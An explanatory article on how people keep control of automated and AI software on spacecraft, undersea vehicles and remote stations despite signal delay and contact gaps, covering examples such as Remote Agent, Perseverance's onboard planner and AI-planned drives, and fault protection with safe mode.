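# Human control of AI on spacecraft, undersea vehicles and polar stations with slow or broken links

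## Delay, gaps in contact and what control requires

Artificial intelligence runs on some machines that people cannot reach quickly, either in person or by signal. They include deep-space probes, vehicles under water or ice, unattended polar stations, and satellites that spend much of each orbit out of range of the ground. The last group includes orbital data centers, which are satellites used mainly for computing. The AI on board may be anything from a program that sorts photographs to a language model that chooses the next action. Engineers had to control distant machines long before any of them carried AI, and most of the methods in use come from that work.

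Control here means being able to see what the machine does, to stop it, and to change it. Seeing depends on telemetry, the measurements and event reports that the machine sends about its own state, and on the downlink that carries them. Stopping and changing depend on the uplink, which carries commands to the machine. Operators can have one of these abilities without the others. NASA's two Viking landers, which worked on Mars from 1976, sent data home through orbiters overhead, but the orbiters could not pass commands down to the landers (Gladden and Waggoner, 2025, *The History of the Use of Orbiter Relay at Mars*).

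Three obstacles weaken these powers. Delay is the time a signal takes to travel. Intermittence means signals can pass only during certain periods, called contact windows. A low data rate limits how much operators can learn or send during a window. Operators can pay for larger antennas to raise the data rate and for more stations or relays to fill the gaps, but they cannot shorten the delay over a given distance.

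### Travel time

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, 299,792 kilometers per second, and one-way light time is distance divided by that speed. Undersea vehicles mostly communicate by sound, which travels at about 1.5 kilometers per second in sea water, because sea water absorbs radio over short distances. The distances below for the Moon and one light-day come from NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, and those for Mars come from NASA's description of its Mars relay network.

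| Path | Distance | Signal speed | One-way time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, satellite overhead | 550 km | 299,792 km/s | 0.002 s |
| Low orbit, same satellite at the horizon | 2,700 km | 299,792 km/s | 0.009 s |
| Moon, average | 384,400 km | 299,792 km/s | 1.3 s |
| Mars, nearest | 54.6 million km | 299,792 km/s | 182 s (3 min) |
| Mars, farthest | 400.2 million km | 299,792 km/s | 1,335 s (22 min) |
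| Voyager 1, 18 November 2026 | 25.9 billion km | 299,792 km/s | 86,400 s (24 h) |
| Undersea vehicle, by sound | 10 km | 1.5 km/s | 6.7 s |

By this measure a vehicle 10 kilometers from its ship is five times as far away as the Moon.

Voyager 1, a NASA probe launched in 1977, is an extreme case of delay. It is now more than one light-day away, so a signal takes over a day to travel each way. *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the crossing on November 18. Four days earlier, the mission team had learned that the probe was no longer sending science or engineering data, according to *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (NASA, 2026). The team still receives a carrier signal, a radio wave with no data on it, but can't use it to see what is happening on board. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) quotes the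 project manager, Suzanne Dodd, as saying, "It takes two days to diagnose anything." The team was still working on the diagnosis on November 27, according to *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026).

### Gaps in contact

A satellite in low orbit has almost no delay but can still be out of contact most of the time. At 550 kilometers up, it circles the Earth in about 95 minutes. Any one ground station has a line of sight to it for at most 12 of those minutes, and on many orbits for none, because the Earth turns and the satellite's track misses the station. Operators can build more stations, though not easily in mid-ocean, or they can send the signal through a relay satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometers above the equator, where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays over one spot. One such relay has a clear path to the low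 satellite for more than half of each orbit, and two or three spaced around the Earth cover all of it. The relay route is at least 71,000 kilometers long and adds about a quarter of a second each way, but for most purposes the extra contact is worth the delay.

A lander on Mars has no line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day because the planet turns. Relay orbiters help, but as Gladden and Waggoner explain, an orbiter in a low circular orbit gives only short contacts, several times a day, bunched in the early morning and late afternoon. Higher and longer orbits give longer contacts with longer waits between them. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated that a ship in one such orbit would, on average, have contact with a landing site in the northern hemisphere for 7 hours 50 minutes, then lose it for 16 hours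 46 minutes.

About every 26 months, the Sun also comes between Earth and Mars, an alignment called solar conjunction. Charged particles near the Sun garble radio signals even before the solar disk blocks them. McBrayer and colleagues calculate that the average outage lasts about 12 days if the link fails whenever Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun, and nearly 20 days if the limit is 3 degrees. NASA JPL's *Mars in a Minute* (2024) explains that a spacecraft can resend missing telemetry later, but part of a command could confuse it, so operators stop sending commands. For about two weeks, they may receive some telemetry but cannot stop or change anything the spacecraft does. A relay spacecraft on Earth's orbit, far ahead of or behind the planet, would route signals around the Sun but add about five minutes of one-way delay.

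### Data rates

Data can flow between a Mars rover and an orbiter overhead at up to 2 million bits per second. Voyager 1's instrument data typically arrived at 160 bits per second in 2013, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Spacecraft Embarks on Historic Journey Into Interstellar Space*. A one-megabyte photograph takes 4 seconds at the first rate and almost 14 hours at the second. A slow link has the least effect on operators' ability to stop a system, because a stop command can be very short. It has more effect on their ability to see what the system is doing, because they get a summary instead of the record they wanted, and on their ability to change the system, because new software is large. A 100-megabyte file takes under seven minutes at 2 million bits per second and 58 days at 160.

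The rate also tends to fall when operators most need data. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) reports that onboard faults substantially cut the communication rates of the Galileo and Deep Space 1 probes. Sometimes operators choose a lower rate because slower signals survive more noise. In *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026) modeled a Mars link at conjunction that fails at 64,000 bits per second but works, with margin to spare, at 4,000. Their model covers signal strength and distance, but not the interference near the Sun.

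### How fast people can react

The shortest time in which people can respond to an event on board is a sum:

reaction time = wait for downlink + travel + human analysis + wait for uplink + travel

On a slow link the time to transmit the message itself comes on top.

*Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA, assumes an unoccupied ship in a low Mars orbit of about two hours, half of it behind the planet and out of contact with Earth. Suppose that a fault occurs just as the ship passes behind Mars, that Mars is at its farthest from Earth, so signals take 22 minutes each way, and that operators need an hour to understand the telemetry and choose a command. Telemetry leaves the ship at minute 60, when contact resumes, and reaches Earth at minute 82. The operators are ready at minute 142, but a command sent then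 would arrive at minute 164, when the ship is behind Mars again. They wait 16 minutes to send it, and it arrives at minute 180, three hours after the fault.

With Mars at its nearest, the same case takes 60 + 3 + 60 + 54 + 3 minutes, which is also three hours, because the signal's shorter trip is offset by a longer wait for the ship to reappear. With no gaps and no time for thought, the round trip would take 6 minutes at the nearest point and 44 at the farthest.

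An undersea vehicle 10 kilometers from its support ship might report by sound every ten minutes and keep its receiver on. If a fault occurs just after a report, the next report goes out 600 seconds later and takes 7 seconds to arrive. The operators decide in two minutes, the ship transmits the command at once, and the command takes another 7 seconds to arrive. The total is 600 + 7 + 120 + 0 + 7 = 734 seconds, a little over 12 minutes. At 1.5 meters per second, the vehicle travels 1.1 kilometers in that time. The sound's travel time accounts for only 14 of the 734 seconds. Reporting every minute would cut the total to 194 seconds but use more of the battery. The waits can be far longer for a vehicle under ice, which cannot surface to use radio.

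Both examples rest on a guess about how long human analysis takes, and that time can be much longer than the rest of the delay. When Voyager 1 developed a similar data fault in November 2023, engineers needed until June 2024 to restore normal science operations, long enough for about a hundred round trips. Delay also seems to slow the analysis. Karasinski (2025), reviewing laboratory studies for NASA, lists a 2014 experiment by Fischer and Mosier in which teams took significantly longer to repair system failures when their messages arrived late, mostly when they communicated by voice. However, teams without a delay may have been more likely to make the wrong repair.

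### Time to criticality

Three hours is plenty of time to respond to some faults but far too little for others. Badger and colleagues measure this by "time to criticality", the time from the first sign of a problem until it critically affects operations if no human responds. They estimated it for each subsystem as it stood in 2018, mostly on the International Space Station, and set a target for the unoccupied ship at Mars.

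| Subsystem | Time to criticality in 2018 | Target at Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Power distribution | Milliseconds | Hours to years |
| Attitude control (which way the craft points) | Seconds to minutes | Hours |
| Cabin pressure | Minutes to hours | Hours |
| Communications | Minutes to hours | Days |
| Power generation | Hours to days | Hours to days |

People can handle a fault from afar only if they can react before the fault becomes critical. If a spacecraft at Mars loses its pointing, people on Earth can't respond in time even when the planets are closest, because the signal's round trip alone takes six minutes. They can't respond in time to a short circuit in low Earth orbit either. Light can make that round trip in under 20 milliseconds, but nobody can read a display that quickly. The space station already handles many such faults through automatic local reactions that don't involve AI.

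The study pairs this measure with three others: how often a system needs planned commands, how often it needs unplanned human intervention, and how often ground controllers must receive telemetry to know its state. Every subsystem must be able to go more than an hour without sending telemetry, because the ship is behind Mars for that long. Every time to criticality must be at least several hours, and the whole ship must be able to operate without ground control for the two to three weeks of conjunction.

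These figures are estimates by subsystem experts, and the targets are design goals that nobody has yet met on a crewed-class ship at Mars. They are useful because time to criticality is partly a design choice. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* treats the transfer of decision-making authority from the ground to onboard intelligence as the only way to overcome slow, low-bandwidth links. Badger and colleagues also want more onboard autonomy, but they describe a second way, building the craft so that faults cause damage more slowly and people have more time to decide what to do. Simpler connections between subsystems and sturdier materials both help with this, as does "safing", the shutdown of some functions to protect the vital ones. Many spacecraft have a safe mode for this purpose, a simple, low-power state in which the craft stops its planned work and waits for commands.

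A measure of the need for autonomy based on delay alone will therefore be misleading. One example is the Autonomy Necessity Score proposed by de Curtò and colleagues, which equals log₁₀(τ + 1) / 5, capped at 1, where τ is the round-trip time in seconds. A low-orbit satellite with a round trip of one second scores 0.06, and a Mars landing with a round trip of 840 seconds scores 0.585. The paper describes the score as derived from the ratio of delay to the time scale of critical events, but the formula contains only the delay. Navigation satellites orbiting Mars get the same 0.585 as the landing, even though many of their problems can wait, while the landing is over in seven minutes, about when the signal that it has begun reaches Earth.

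### Four kinds of onboard software

When people cannot react in time, something on board must. What that something is affects how well operators can foresee its actions.

A *stored command sequence* is a list of commands that people write and check on Earth and the onboard computer carries out at set times. Gladden and Waggoner say distant spacecraft need such sequences because signals take too long to travel there and back for a quick exchange. Operators know each command in advance, but not what will happen when it is carried out.

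A *planner* receives a goal and a set of limits and works out the steps itself. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes an experiment in which astronauts on the space station chose tasks for Rollin' Justin, a robot on Earth, and the robot's software planned and executed the movements. A planner's operators know the goal and the limits but may learn the exact steps only afterwards.

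A *learned controller* turns sensor readings into actions using a rule learned from examples or trial runs. The rule is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and nobody can read it like a list of commands. The rule need not change in flight. The satellites Φ-Sat-1 and CogniSAT-6 run fixed neural networks, and *Fast Instinct, Slow Reason* (2026) points out that such systems change only when they receive new weights. Jeremy Frank, who led a planning and scheduling group at NASA, predicted in 2020 that spacecraft would not learn in flight (ASU News, *Autonomous spacecraft?*).

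A *language-model agent* combines a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with tools such as a camera or an image detector. The model writes out a step, software carries it out, the result goes back into the model, and the cycle repeats. Operators can instruct the agent in ordinary words, and the range of things it might do is the widest of the four. Researchers have built several systems that put a language model in control of a spacecraft or its payload, the equipment it carries to do its job. Language models can also help with planning on Earth. Anthropic's model Claude helped make a plan for NASA's Perseverance rover, and the plan was checked against a digital copy of the rover before it was sent to Mars.

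Making decisions on board avoids the signal delay, but the onboard computer still needs time to produce an answer. The agent in *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026), running on a small computer of the kind a satellite might carry, took an average of 16 seconds to produce the first word of its answer on one task and 29 seconds on another. The paper rules out using the agent for time-critical control. De Curtò and colleagues got answers from three language models within 2 seconds, but those models ran on a cloud service, and the best one chose correctly in 80 percent of cases across ten invented emergencies. Neither result is good enough for a pointing fault that turns critical in seconds. If a fault allows an hour, speed is no longer a problem, but wrong answers still are.

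CORVUS, a system design in *Fast Instinct, Slow Reason*, prepares routine choices on the ground and sends them up as a compact skill, which runs on board without a language model. The agent handles only exceptions and new goals, within set bounds.

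## Which decisions operators hand to the machine

Before a machine goes out of reach, its operators set its delegated authority, meaning the decisions it may make without their approval. Spacecraft operators have expanded this authority in steps. They first sent commands that ran at set times, then commands that ran when certain conditions were met, and then goals that onboard software turns into actions.

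Suppose operators want a Mars rover to drive up to a rock and photograph it. With timed commands, they tell it to start driving at 13:00 and take the picture at 15:00. If a fault ends the drive at 13:10, the rover still takes a picture at 15:00, but of the wrong patch of ground. With a conditional command, they tell it to take the picture only if the drive succeeded. Operators write every branch themselves, so they can list everything the rover might do, though they won't know which branch it followed until telemetry arrives. With a goal, they ask for the picture any time before 16:30, provided the drive has succeeded and the battery is above a certain charge. Onboard software then works out when to warm the motors, when to drive and when to sleep. It could produce more schedules than anyone can check, so operators instead check the limits and the software that must stay within them.

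A European standard on how operators run spacecraft, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, has a similar scale.

| Level | What operators send | What the onboard computer settles |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Commands to carry out at once | Very little beyond basic safety |
| E2 | A list of commands with times | Nothing beyond keeping to the list |
| E3 | Procedures with conditions | Which branch to follow, and when |
| E4 | Goals | Which actions to take, and how to replan |

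One craft can work at several levels of autonomy on the same day. The Perseverance rover on Mars chooses its own route around boulders, but scientists on Earth decide which rocks it drills.

### Remote Agent, EO-1 and AEGIS

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Operators sent goals, and an onboard planner turned them into a schedule. An executive program carried out the schedule, while a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what had broken. Engineers tested the diagnosis program by simulating faults, including a camera that would not switch off and a stuck thruster valve.

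The run began on May 17. The next morning, engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. Telemetry showed that the spacecraft was healthy and the program was still running, but the schedule had stopped. Two processes inside the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for the other to act. This could happen only if the two reached a piece of code in one particular order, which they had never done in thousands of chances on the ground. The executive still accepted simple commands from Earth, so the team used them to gather evidence, then ended the run and took back control. They traced the error the same day. They judged it unlikely to recur, so on May 21 they ran a new six-hour test and met the remaining objectives.

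The deadlock did no harm, because the stalled schedule was not urgent and operators could still get commands through. Ordinary testing is poor at finding such errors. Before the flight, NASA researchers had checked another part of the executive with a model checker, a program that works through every possible order of events in a simplified model of the software. They found five errors, including one of the same type that later occurred in flight.

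Engineers gave a planner authority for much longer on EO-1, a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth from low orbit. They began testing the software, called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, in 2003 and used it for routine operations from late 2004 until the mission ended in 2017. After the satellite took a picture, the software searched it for signs of eruptions, floods or thawing ice. If it found any, the planner, CASPER, could drop a less important observation and schedule another picture. In May 2004, the software detected heat from the lava lake on Mount Erebus in Antarctica, and the satellite took a second picture the same day with no instruction from the ground.

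EO-1's engineers guarded against each hazard in several places. For example, an instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long, so operators paired every command to switch it on with one to switch it off. The planner, CASPER, limited how long the instrument could be used, and the executive had a rule for turning it off if it overran. The satellite's original fault protection would do the same if all the other safeguards failed. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) recounts that CASPER's developers also tested it with typical, extreme and random values for the conditions it might meet.

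Rover teams handed over decisions more slowly. In 2007, engineers proposed two programs for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, CASPER to schedule the day and AEGIS to pick targets for the instruments. The mission approved only AEGIS, which went into use in 2010, according to a talk by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rovers (JPL, 2025). AEGIS searches a photograph for rocks, ranks them by properties scientists specify, such as size or brightness, and points an instrument at the best match. A wrong choice wastes little more than one measurement. AEGIS has aimed a laser instrument on the rover Curiosity since 2016. Its developers reported in 2017 that, over 2.5 kilometers of new terrain, it picked the most wanted type of material more than 93 percent of the time, and they estimated that aiming without it would have succeeded about 24 percent of the time.

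Operators leave an even narrower decision to PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the Perseverance rover's arm. It scans a rock point by point and measures for longer wherever the composition matches rules that scientists have written. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) reports that the instrument had worked this way for more than 951 Martian days (sols).

### How Perseverance drives itself

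A bad driving decision can end a rover's mission, so people keep more of the decision. Human planners choose the destination and mark keep-out zones on the map. As it drives, the rover takes pairs of pictures, builds a terrain map from them and picks a path around rocks and keep-out zones. Its wheels can slip, so it also compares successive pictures to measure how far it has moved, a method called visual odometry.

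How much of Perseverance's driving counts as autonomous depends on the definition. *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026) gives about 90 percent for the rover's first 1,312 sols, against 6.2 percent for Curiosity. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also gives over 90 percent, for the 42.3 kilometers up to December 2025. But its breakdown by driving mode shows that the rover was free to steer around hazards for only 75 percent of that distance. For another 23 percent, it directly followed the path sent from Earth. The 75 percent figure is the better measure of delegated authority, because the higher one may include stretches where the software assessed the terrain but could not change the route. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) worded an earlier figure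 that way, reporting that the mission had used the system to "evaluate" 88 percent of the first 17.7 kilometers.

The Perseverance rover has covered long distances between commands by driving itself. On one Martian day in June 2025, it drove 411.7 meters, choosing its own path for 403 of them. By October 11, 2026, it had driven more than 45 kilometers, farther than any other vehicle beyond Earth, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

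People also set limits on what the software may choose, and cautious limits can stop it from acting. When Perseverance landed, its driving software could not pick a path that tilted the rover by more than 16 degrees. Engineers had based that limit on the worst performance of a test copy of Curiosity on sand dunes. The limit allowed nearly all driving on the crater floor for three years. From March 20 to May 24, 2024, steeper ground and denser rocks made self-driving impossible. A special team ran many randomized simulations to check that a higher limit would not harm performance, and also changed some of the software.

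Late in 2024, the rover reached ground with too little visible detail for its cameras to track. Visual odometry failed 34 times within 75 meters, 42 percent of all visual odometry failures on the mission up to December 2025. On the first two drives, the rover stopped and waited, as its fault protection required. For the third, the planners switched off that response and required only one successful measurement every 20 meters. They chose 20 meters because the ground had proved firm and the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. The failures continued for 26 meters, until the rover reached terrain with more detail. The software had stopped correctly under its rules, but it could not determine that the rule was stricter than necessary in this place.

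Engineers have since also let the rover correct its own estimated position. The software matches the rover's pictures to a map made from orbit, so the rover can drive farther on a single plan. The program runs on a fast commercial processor with faulty memory, so the rover accepts an answer only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimeters. In the first full use, on February 2, 2026, one run failed and the next two agreed.

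### The planner that runs the rover's day

Perseverance got an onboard scheduler 16 years after engineers proposed one for the earlier rovers. The On Board Planner arrived in a software update and took control on October 5, 2023. Until then, the rover did everything at times the ground team had fixed in advance (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*).

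Scheduling a rover's activities at fixed times wastes energy. Perseverance uses more power than it generates whenever its computer is awake, which it must be for most work. Operators can't predict exactly how long a drive will take or how cold the motors will be, so they allowed wide margins, and the rover sat idle when work finished early. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of Curiosity in which activities used an average of 28 percent less time and energy than planned.

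Operators now send the rover a file of up to 100 activities. Each has a priority and a time window in which it may run, and some depend on others. The planner takes the activity with the highest priority, schedules it where it fits the limits on time and energy, and moves on to the next. It never goes back to move an activity it has already placed, so it can miss a better schedule, but this saves computation on a 133-megahertz processor that it shares with the rest of the flight software. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), the developers also proved that the calculation always ends by showing that each part of it is bounded. A second program starts the activities, moving them earlier when there is room and later when something overruns. The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, and when one ends much earlier or later than expected.

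This makes it harder for operators to predict what will be done. Suppose the battery allows three hours awake, and the operators ask for a two-hour drive, a 90-minute scan and an hour of photographs, in that order of priority. The planner schedules the drive, skips the scan because it doesn't fit, and schedules the photographs. If the drive then ends half an hour early, 90 minutes remain. The planner goes through the list again from the top and schedules the scan, which leaves no time for the photographs. The operators learn whether they will get the scan or the photographs only from the next telemetry.

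Operators use dependencies to limit how the planner can change the schedule. An activity can require that another has succeeded, that it has finished whether or not it succeeded, or that it has either finished or never entered the schedule. Parjan and Gaines describe a test in which one activity was made to fail. The planner dropped the activity that required its success but still ran two later ones that did not. Operators also set the minimum battery charge, the peak power and the charge that must be left for the next plan. The steps inside each activity remain a sequence of commands from the ground. Even so, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes a planner with wide authority, which decides what the rover does and when, and schedules its shutdowns.

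Before handing that over, the team tested the software against 154 requirements and resolved 57 anomalies, some by changing the software and others by adding a rule for operators. The team adapted plans that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars and ran them in a simulator with the planner in control. They also held three short trials on the rover between May and July 2023, and more than 150 staff completed training. Operators had to learn, among other things, that the planner can use up time they had left as a margin. A spare half-hour before a drive used to protect the drive if earlier work ran long. The planner may fill that half-hour, so operators now have to set a time at which the earlier work must stop.

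By December 2025, the planner had run for more than 700 sols and revised the schedule about 16 times a day, according to a later talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026). In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported a paper's finding that the planner had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent. Some of that gain could come from optional activities, which operators list in case energy is left over. According to Chien's earlier talk, the rover completed 96 percent of these over more than 300 sols, which added about 7.7 percent to its planned work. Chien considers it more valuable that the rover has more charge left at the end of a plan, because the mission can then skip sols it would have spent recharging.

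A gain of this size is plausible but hard to measure exactly, because Perseverance cannot repeat the same sol with and without the planner, and it has crossed different terrain since the change. Most of the published details also come from the team that built the planner.

### A language model plans two drives

On December 8 and 10, 2025, the Perseverance rover drove routes planned by Claude, an AI model on Earth. Normally, human planners study the terrain and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. This time the model analyzed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) adds that the model built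 the route in segments of about 10 meters, revised its own work and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format for rover instructions.

Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through the digital copy of the rover, checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, and then made a few changes by hand. JPL's description of a route made "without the input of human route planners" therefore fits the draft better than the final commands. The rover drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second.

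The rover carried out the drives with its own software, evaluating possible paths as it went. *Astronomy* says the model executed the drives as well, but JPL's account doesn't support that. In the demonstration, the model did a large share of the planning but had no authority on Mars. Engineers could reject a bad route before sending it from Earth, so signal delay didn't affect their review. Two successful drives are too few to show how often engineers would need to reject a route.

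### No command needed and no command possible

AstroForge, an American company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to go much further. Its Autonomy-1 mission, due for launch in 2027, is supposed to complete everything after separation from the rocket "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The company lost contact with its previous craft, Odin, soon after launch in February 2025, so it has reason to want one that can operate alone.

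A mission that needs no commands may still be able to receive them. Remote Agent needed none while its plan was running, but engineers sent some when the plan stalled. During solar conjunction, by contrast, engineers cannot command a Mars rover for about two weeks, even if it needs help. AstroForge's promise that its craft will need no commands leaves open whether the craft can receive them.

Operators can intervene only if the craft keeps a receiver powered, its software puts valid commands ahead of its own plan, telemetry shows that something is wrong, and someone on the ground is watching. This takes power, antenna time and wages, so a company that expects to send no commands may be tempted to cut back. It could then be unable to stop the onboard software when it wanted to.

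Perseverance's operators, by contrast, gave the rover less freedom when they could not send it commands. For the conjunction from November 8 to December 1, 2023, they switched from the month-old planner back to a fixed sequence. Caution may not have been the only reason, since a parked rover has little use for a flexible schedule.

### How much more to delegate

The case for delegating more to AI rests partly on distance and partly on the number of spacecraft. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, argues that delay, uncertain surroundings and urgent decisions make both purely manual control and rigid programs inadequate for many future missions. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, argues for delegating control of satellites near Earth, where delay is slight but constellations are growing too large for human operators to manage easily. Halliwell questions whether the space industry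 will allow it.

By contrast, Tremper (2026) argues in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI is not yet intelligent enough to deal with the unknown and keep human travelers safe. The flight record partly supports this view. Perseverance's planner handles variation that its designers expected, such as a cold morning or a drive that ends early, well. But when the rover's software encountered steep slopes or featureless sand that its settings did not allow for, it stopped and people worked out how to proceed. Stopping is a good response for a rover parked on Mars, which can usually wait, but it would be a poor one during a landing or on a ship losing cabin pressure.

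None of those programs was a modern language model, so their failures are weak evidence of how well one would handle a surprise. Language models are far more flexible, but they have been tested less in flight. The best model scored 80 percent in de Curtò and colleagues' invented emergencies, which is too low for irreversible decisions. Other learned systems that have flown, such as a neural network that controlled which way a small satellite pointed, have so far handled narrow tasks.

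There is stronger evidence that delegating decisions to onboard software raises a craft's output than that it helps the craft survive. Perseverance's planner has saved energy and added observations, while Remote Agent mostly repaired faults that engineers had simulated. A craft that cannot wait for people must protect itself, but most spacecraft do this with fault protection, which is much simpler than a planner and can override one.

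## Spacecraft fault protection, safe mode and the command-loss timer

Fault protection is the onboard hardware and software that detects faults and responds to them without waiting for people. When a measurement falls outside its limits, fault protection runs a response that engineers wrote in advance.

JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) sets out a practice used on the Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini probes. The spacecraft handles a fault itself only if operators cannot practicably respond, or if the fault needs action within two weeks of its detection. Operators handle all other faults. They also diagnose every fault and return the spacecraft to normal operation, even when it made the first response.

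This division makes sense because, as NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) explains, a fault usually creates two deadlines. Something must contain the fault within its time to criticality, for example by cutting power to the failing part. Later, someone must restore the lost function before the mission misses too many observations or uses too much fuel. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes a possible fault on Cassini, a probe that orbited Saturn, for which people would miss the first deadline. If a valve failed to close after the craft had pressurized its tanks, the pressure could become catastrophic before the first high reading reached Earth, more than an hour later.

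### From a measurement to a response

The basic unit of fault protection is a monitor, which checks a measurement and requests a response if the value stays outside its limits. Ossing, Wilson and colleagues, in *STEREO Superior Solar Conjunction Mission Phase*, give an example of the kind of rule used on STEREO, a pair of NASA spacecraft that observe the Sun. If an instrument's temperature reads above 50 degrees for 10 seconds, the spacecraft turns the instrument off.

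Suppose the craft reads that sensor once a second. The monitor starts a count at the first reading above the 50-degree threshold. Each further high reading adds one, and any reading below the threshold resets the count to zero. When the count reaches ten, the monitor requests the response. This count, known as a persistence filter, keeps a stray reading from switching off a healthy instrument, but it also delays the response to a real fault by ten seconds.

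Engineers have to balance missed faults against false alarms for every monitor. Hogan (2009), in *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, warns that a loose threshold can let a fault damage hardware, while a tight one can interrupt the mission unnecessarily. The right thresholds change as parts age, so operators need to be able to adjust them by command without rewriting the software. JPL's practice requires independent detections to agree before the craft acts when a false alarm would have severe results, such as an irreversible change of hardware.

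Responses start small where possible. Suppose a gyroscope, which measures how fast the craft is turning, begins to give bad readings. The pointing subsystem first switches to a spare gyroscope. If the craft still points the wrong way, the fault may lie in the wiring, the processor or a thruster, so the next response replaces the whole chain. If that fails too, the craft goes into safe mode. Morgan explains that a subsystem may handle a fault alone only if its recovery does not disturb other subsystems. Software in the main computer handles all other faults. Engineers can set longer counts for the monitors that trigger more drastic responses, so that the local monitors can act first.

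At minimum, JPL requires fault protection to handle one fault at a time, on the simplifying assumption that the next fault arrives only after the craft has finished responding to the first. Designers also assume that a failure in one unit cannot spread to its spare. The same document reports numerous cases at JPL in which a backup failed to take over when the primary unit stopped working.

### When the computer stops or the power drops

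A software monitor cannot detect that the software itself has stopped, so engineers add a watchdog timer. While the software runs normally, it sends a changing signal to a separate circuit. If the signal stops for a set time, the circuit signals a failure, which can restart the computer or hand control to a spare. Hogan recommends giving the circuit its own board and power supply, so that whatever stopped the computer is less likely to stop the watchdog too.

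A watchdog can detect that a program has stopped, but not that it is producing wrong answers. Hogan describes a similar weakness that engineers found in a spacecraft's command unit. The unit checked an internal data link by having one part write a "heartbeat" to another, but the check accepted any write, whatever values it contained. A short circuit could have corrupted the data used for pointing and power while the check still passed.

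Loss of power is more urgent because the main computer needs power to run any other response. Hardware therefore monitors the voltage. If it stays below a set value for a set time, the power system disconnects everything the craft can do without and reports the event to the command computer. Circuits that hold critical memory stay powered.

On Cassini, the response to a short circuit in one of its three radioisotope generators, which make electricity from the heat of radioactive decay, had two stages. In the first, the power system isolated all three generators and disconnected non-essential equipment. Once the voltage had recovered, it turned the essential equipment back on and recorded what had happened. This stage could be fast because it did not have to find the cause. In the second, the main computer read the record, reconnected the two good generators and put the spacecraft into safe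 mode.

### Entering safe mode

Safe mode is for faults that call for more than a local repair, including ones that nobody foresaw. A typical entry goes in this order:

1. The computer ends the stored sequence, so the planned commands stop.
2. It switches off non-essential loads, which usually include the science instruments.
3. The craft turns to an attitude in which it can get enough power without overheating. For a craft with solar panels, that often means facing them toward the Sun.
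4. It switches to a low-gain antenna, which covers a wide angle and needs little pointing, and opens a slow radio link.

STEREO's emergency link received commands at 7.8 bits per second and returned telemetry at 11.7. At that rate, a 100-byte command takes more than a minute and a half to send. The link is far too slow for science data, but it can carry the few measurements operators need and the commands to begin a recovery. The spacecraft must still reject commands from anyone else.

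In JPL's practice, safe mode has three aims, ranked in case they conflict. The spacecraft should first keep its hardware in a safe state, then provide an uplink, then a downlink. Hardware comes first because a radio is useless on a spacecraft that no longer works, but JPL still requires an uplink in the long term. The uplink ranks above the downlink because a spacecraft that receives a command may carry it out even if it can't reply. Without an uplink, operators can only monitor the spacecraft.

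The craft should be able to stay in this state for at least two weeks. It records what led up to the fault and which responses ran, so that people can reconstruct the events. If a response ends an ordinary sequence, the craft should not resume that sequence by itself. Operators decide when to start again and with what plan.

### Mars Global Surveyor's safe attitude

How well a safe mode protects a spacecraft depends on how well its designers judged what is safe. Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter, had worked for ten years, longer than any earlier spacecraft sent to Mars, when it stopped communicating in November 2006, according to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007). The problem began five months earlier with a routine software load meant to bring its two processors into agreement. Two of the memory addresses were wrong, according to a public account in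 SpaceNews, so the load overwrote other data. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) identifies the damaged data as positioning parameters. The damaged parameters did no harm until the spacecraft used them.

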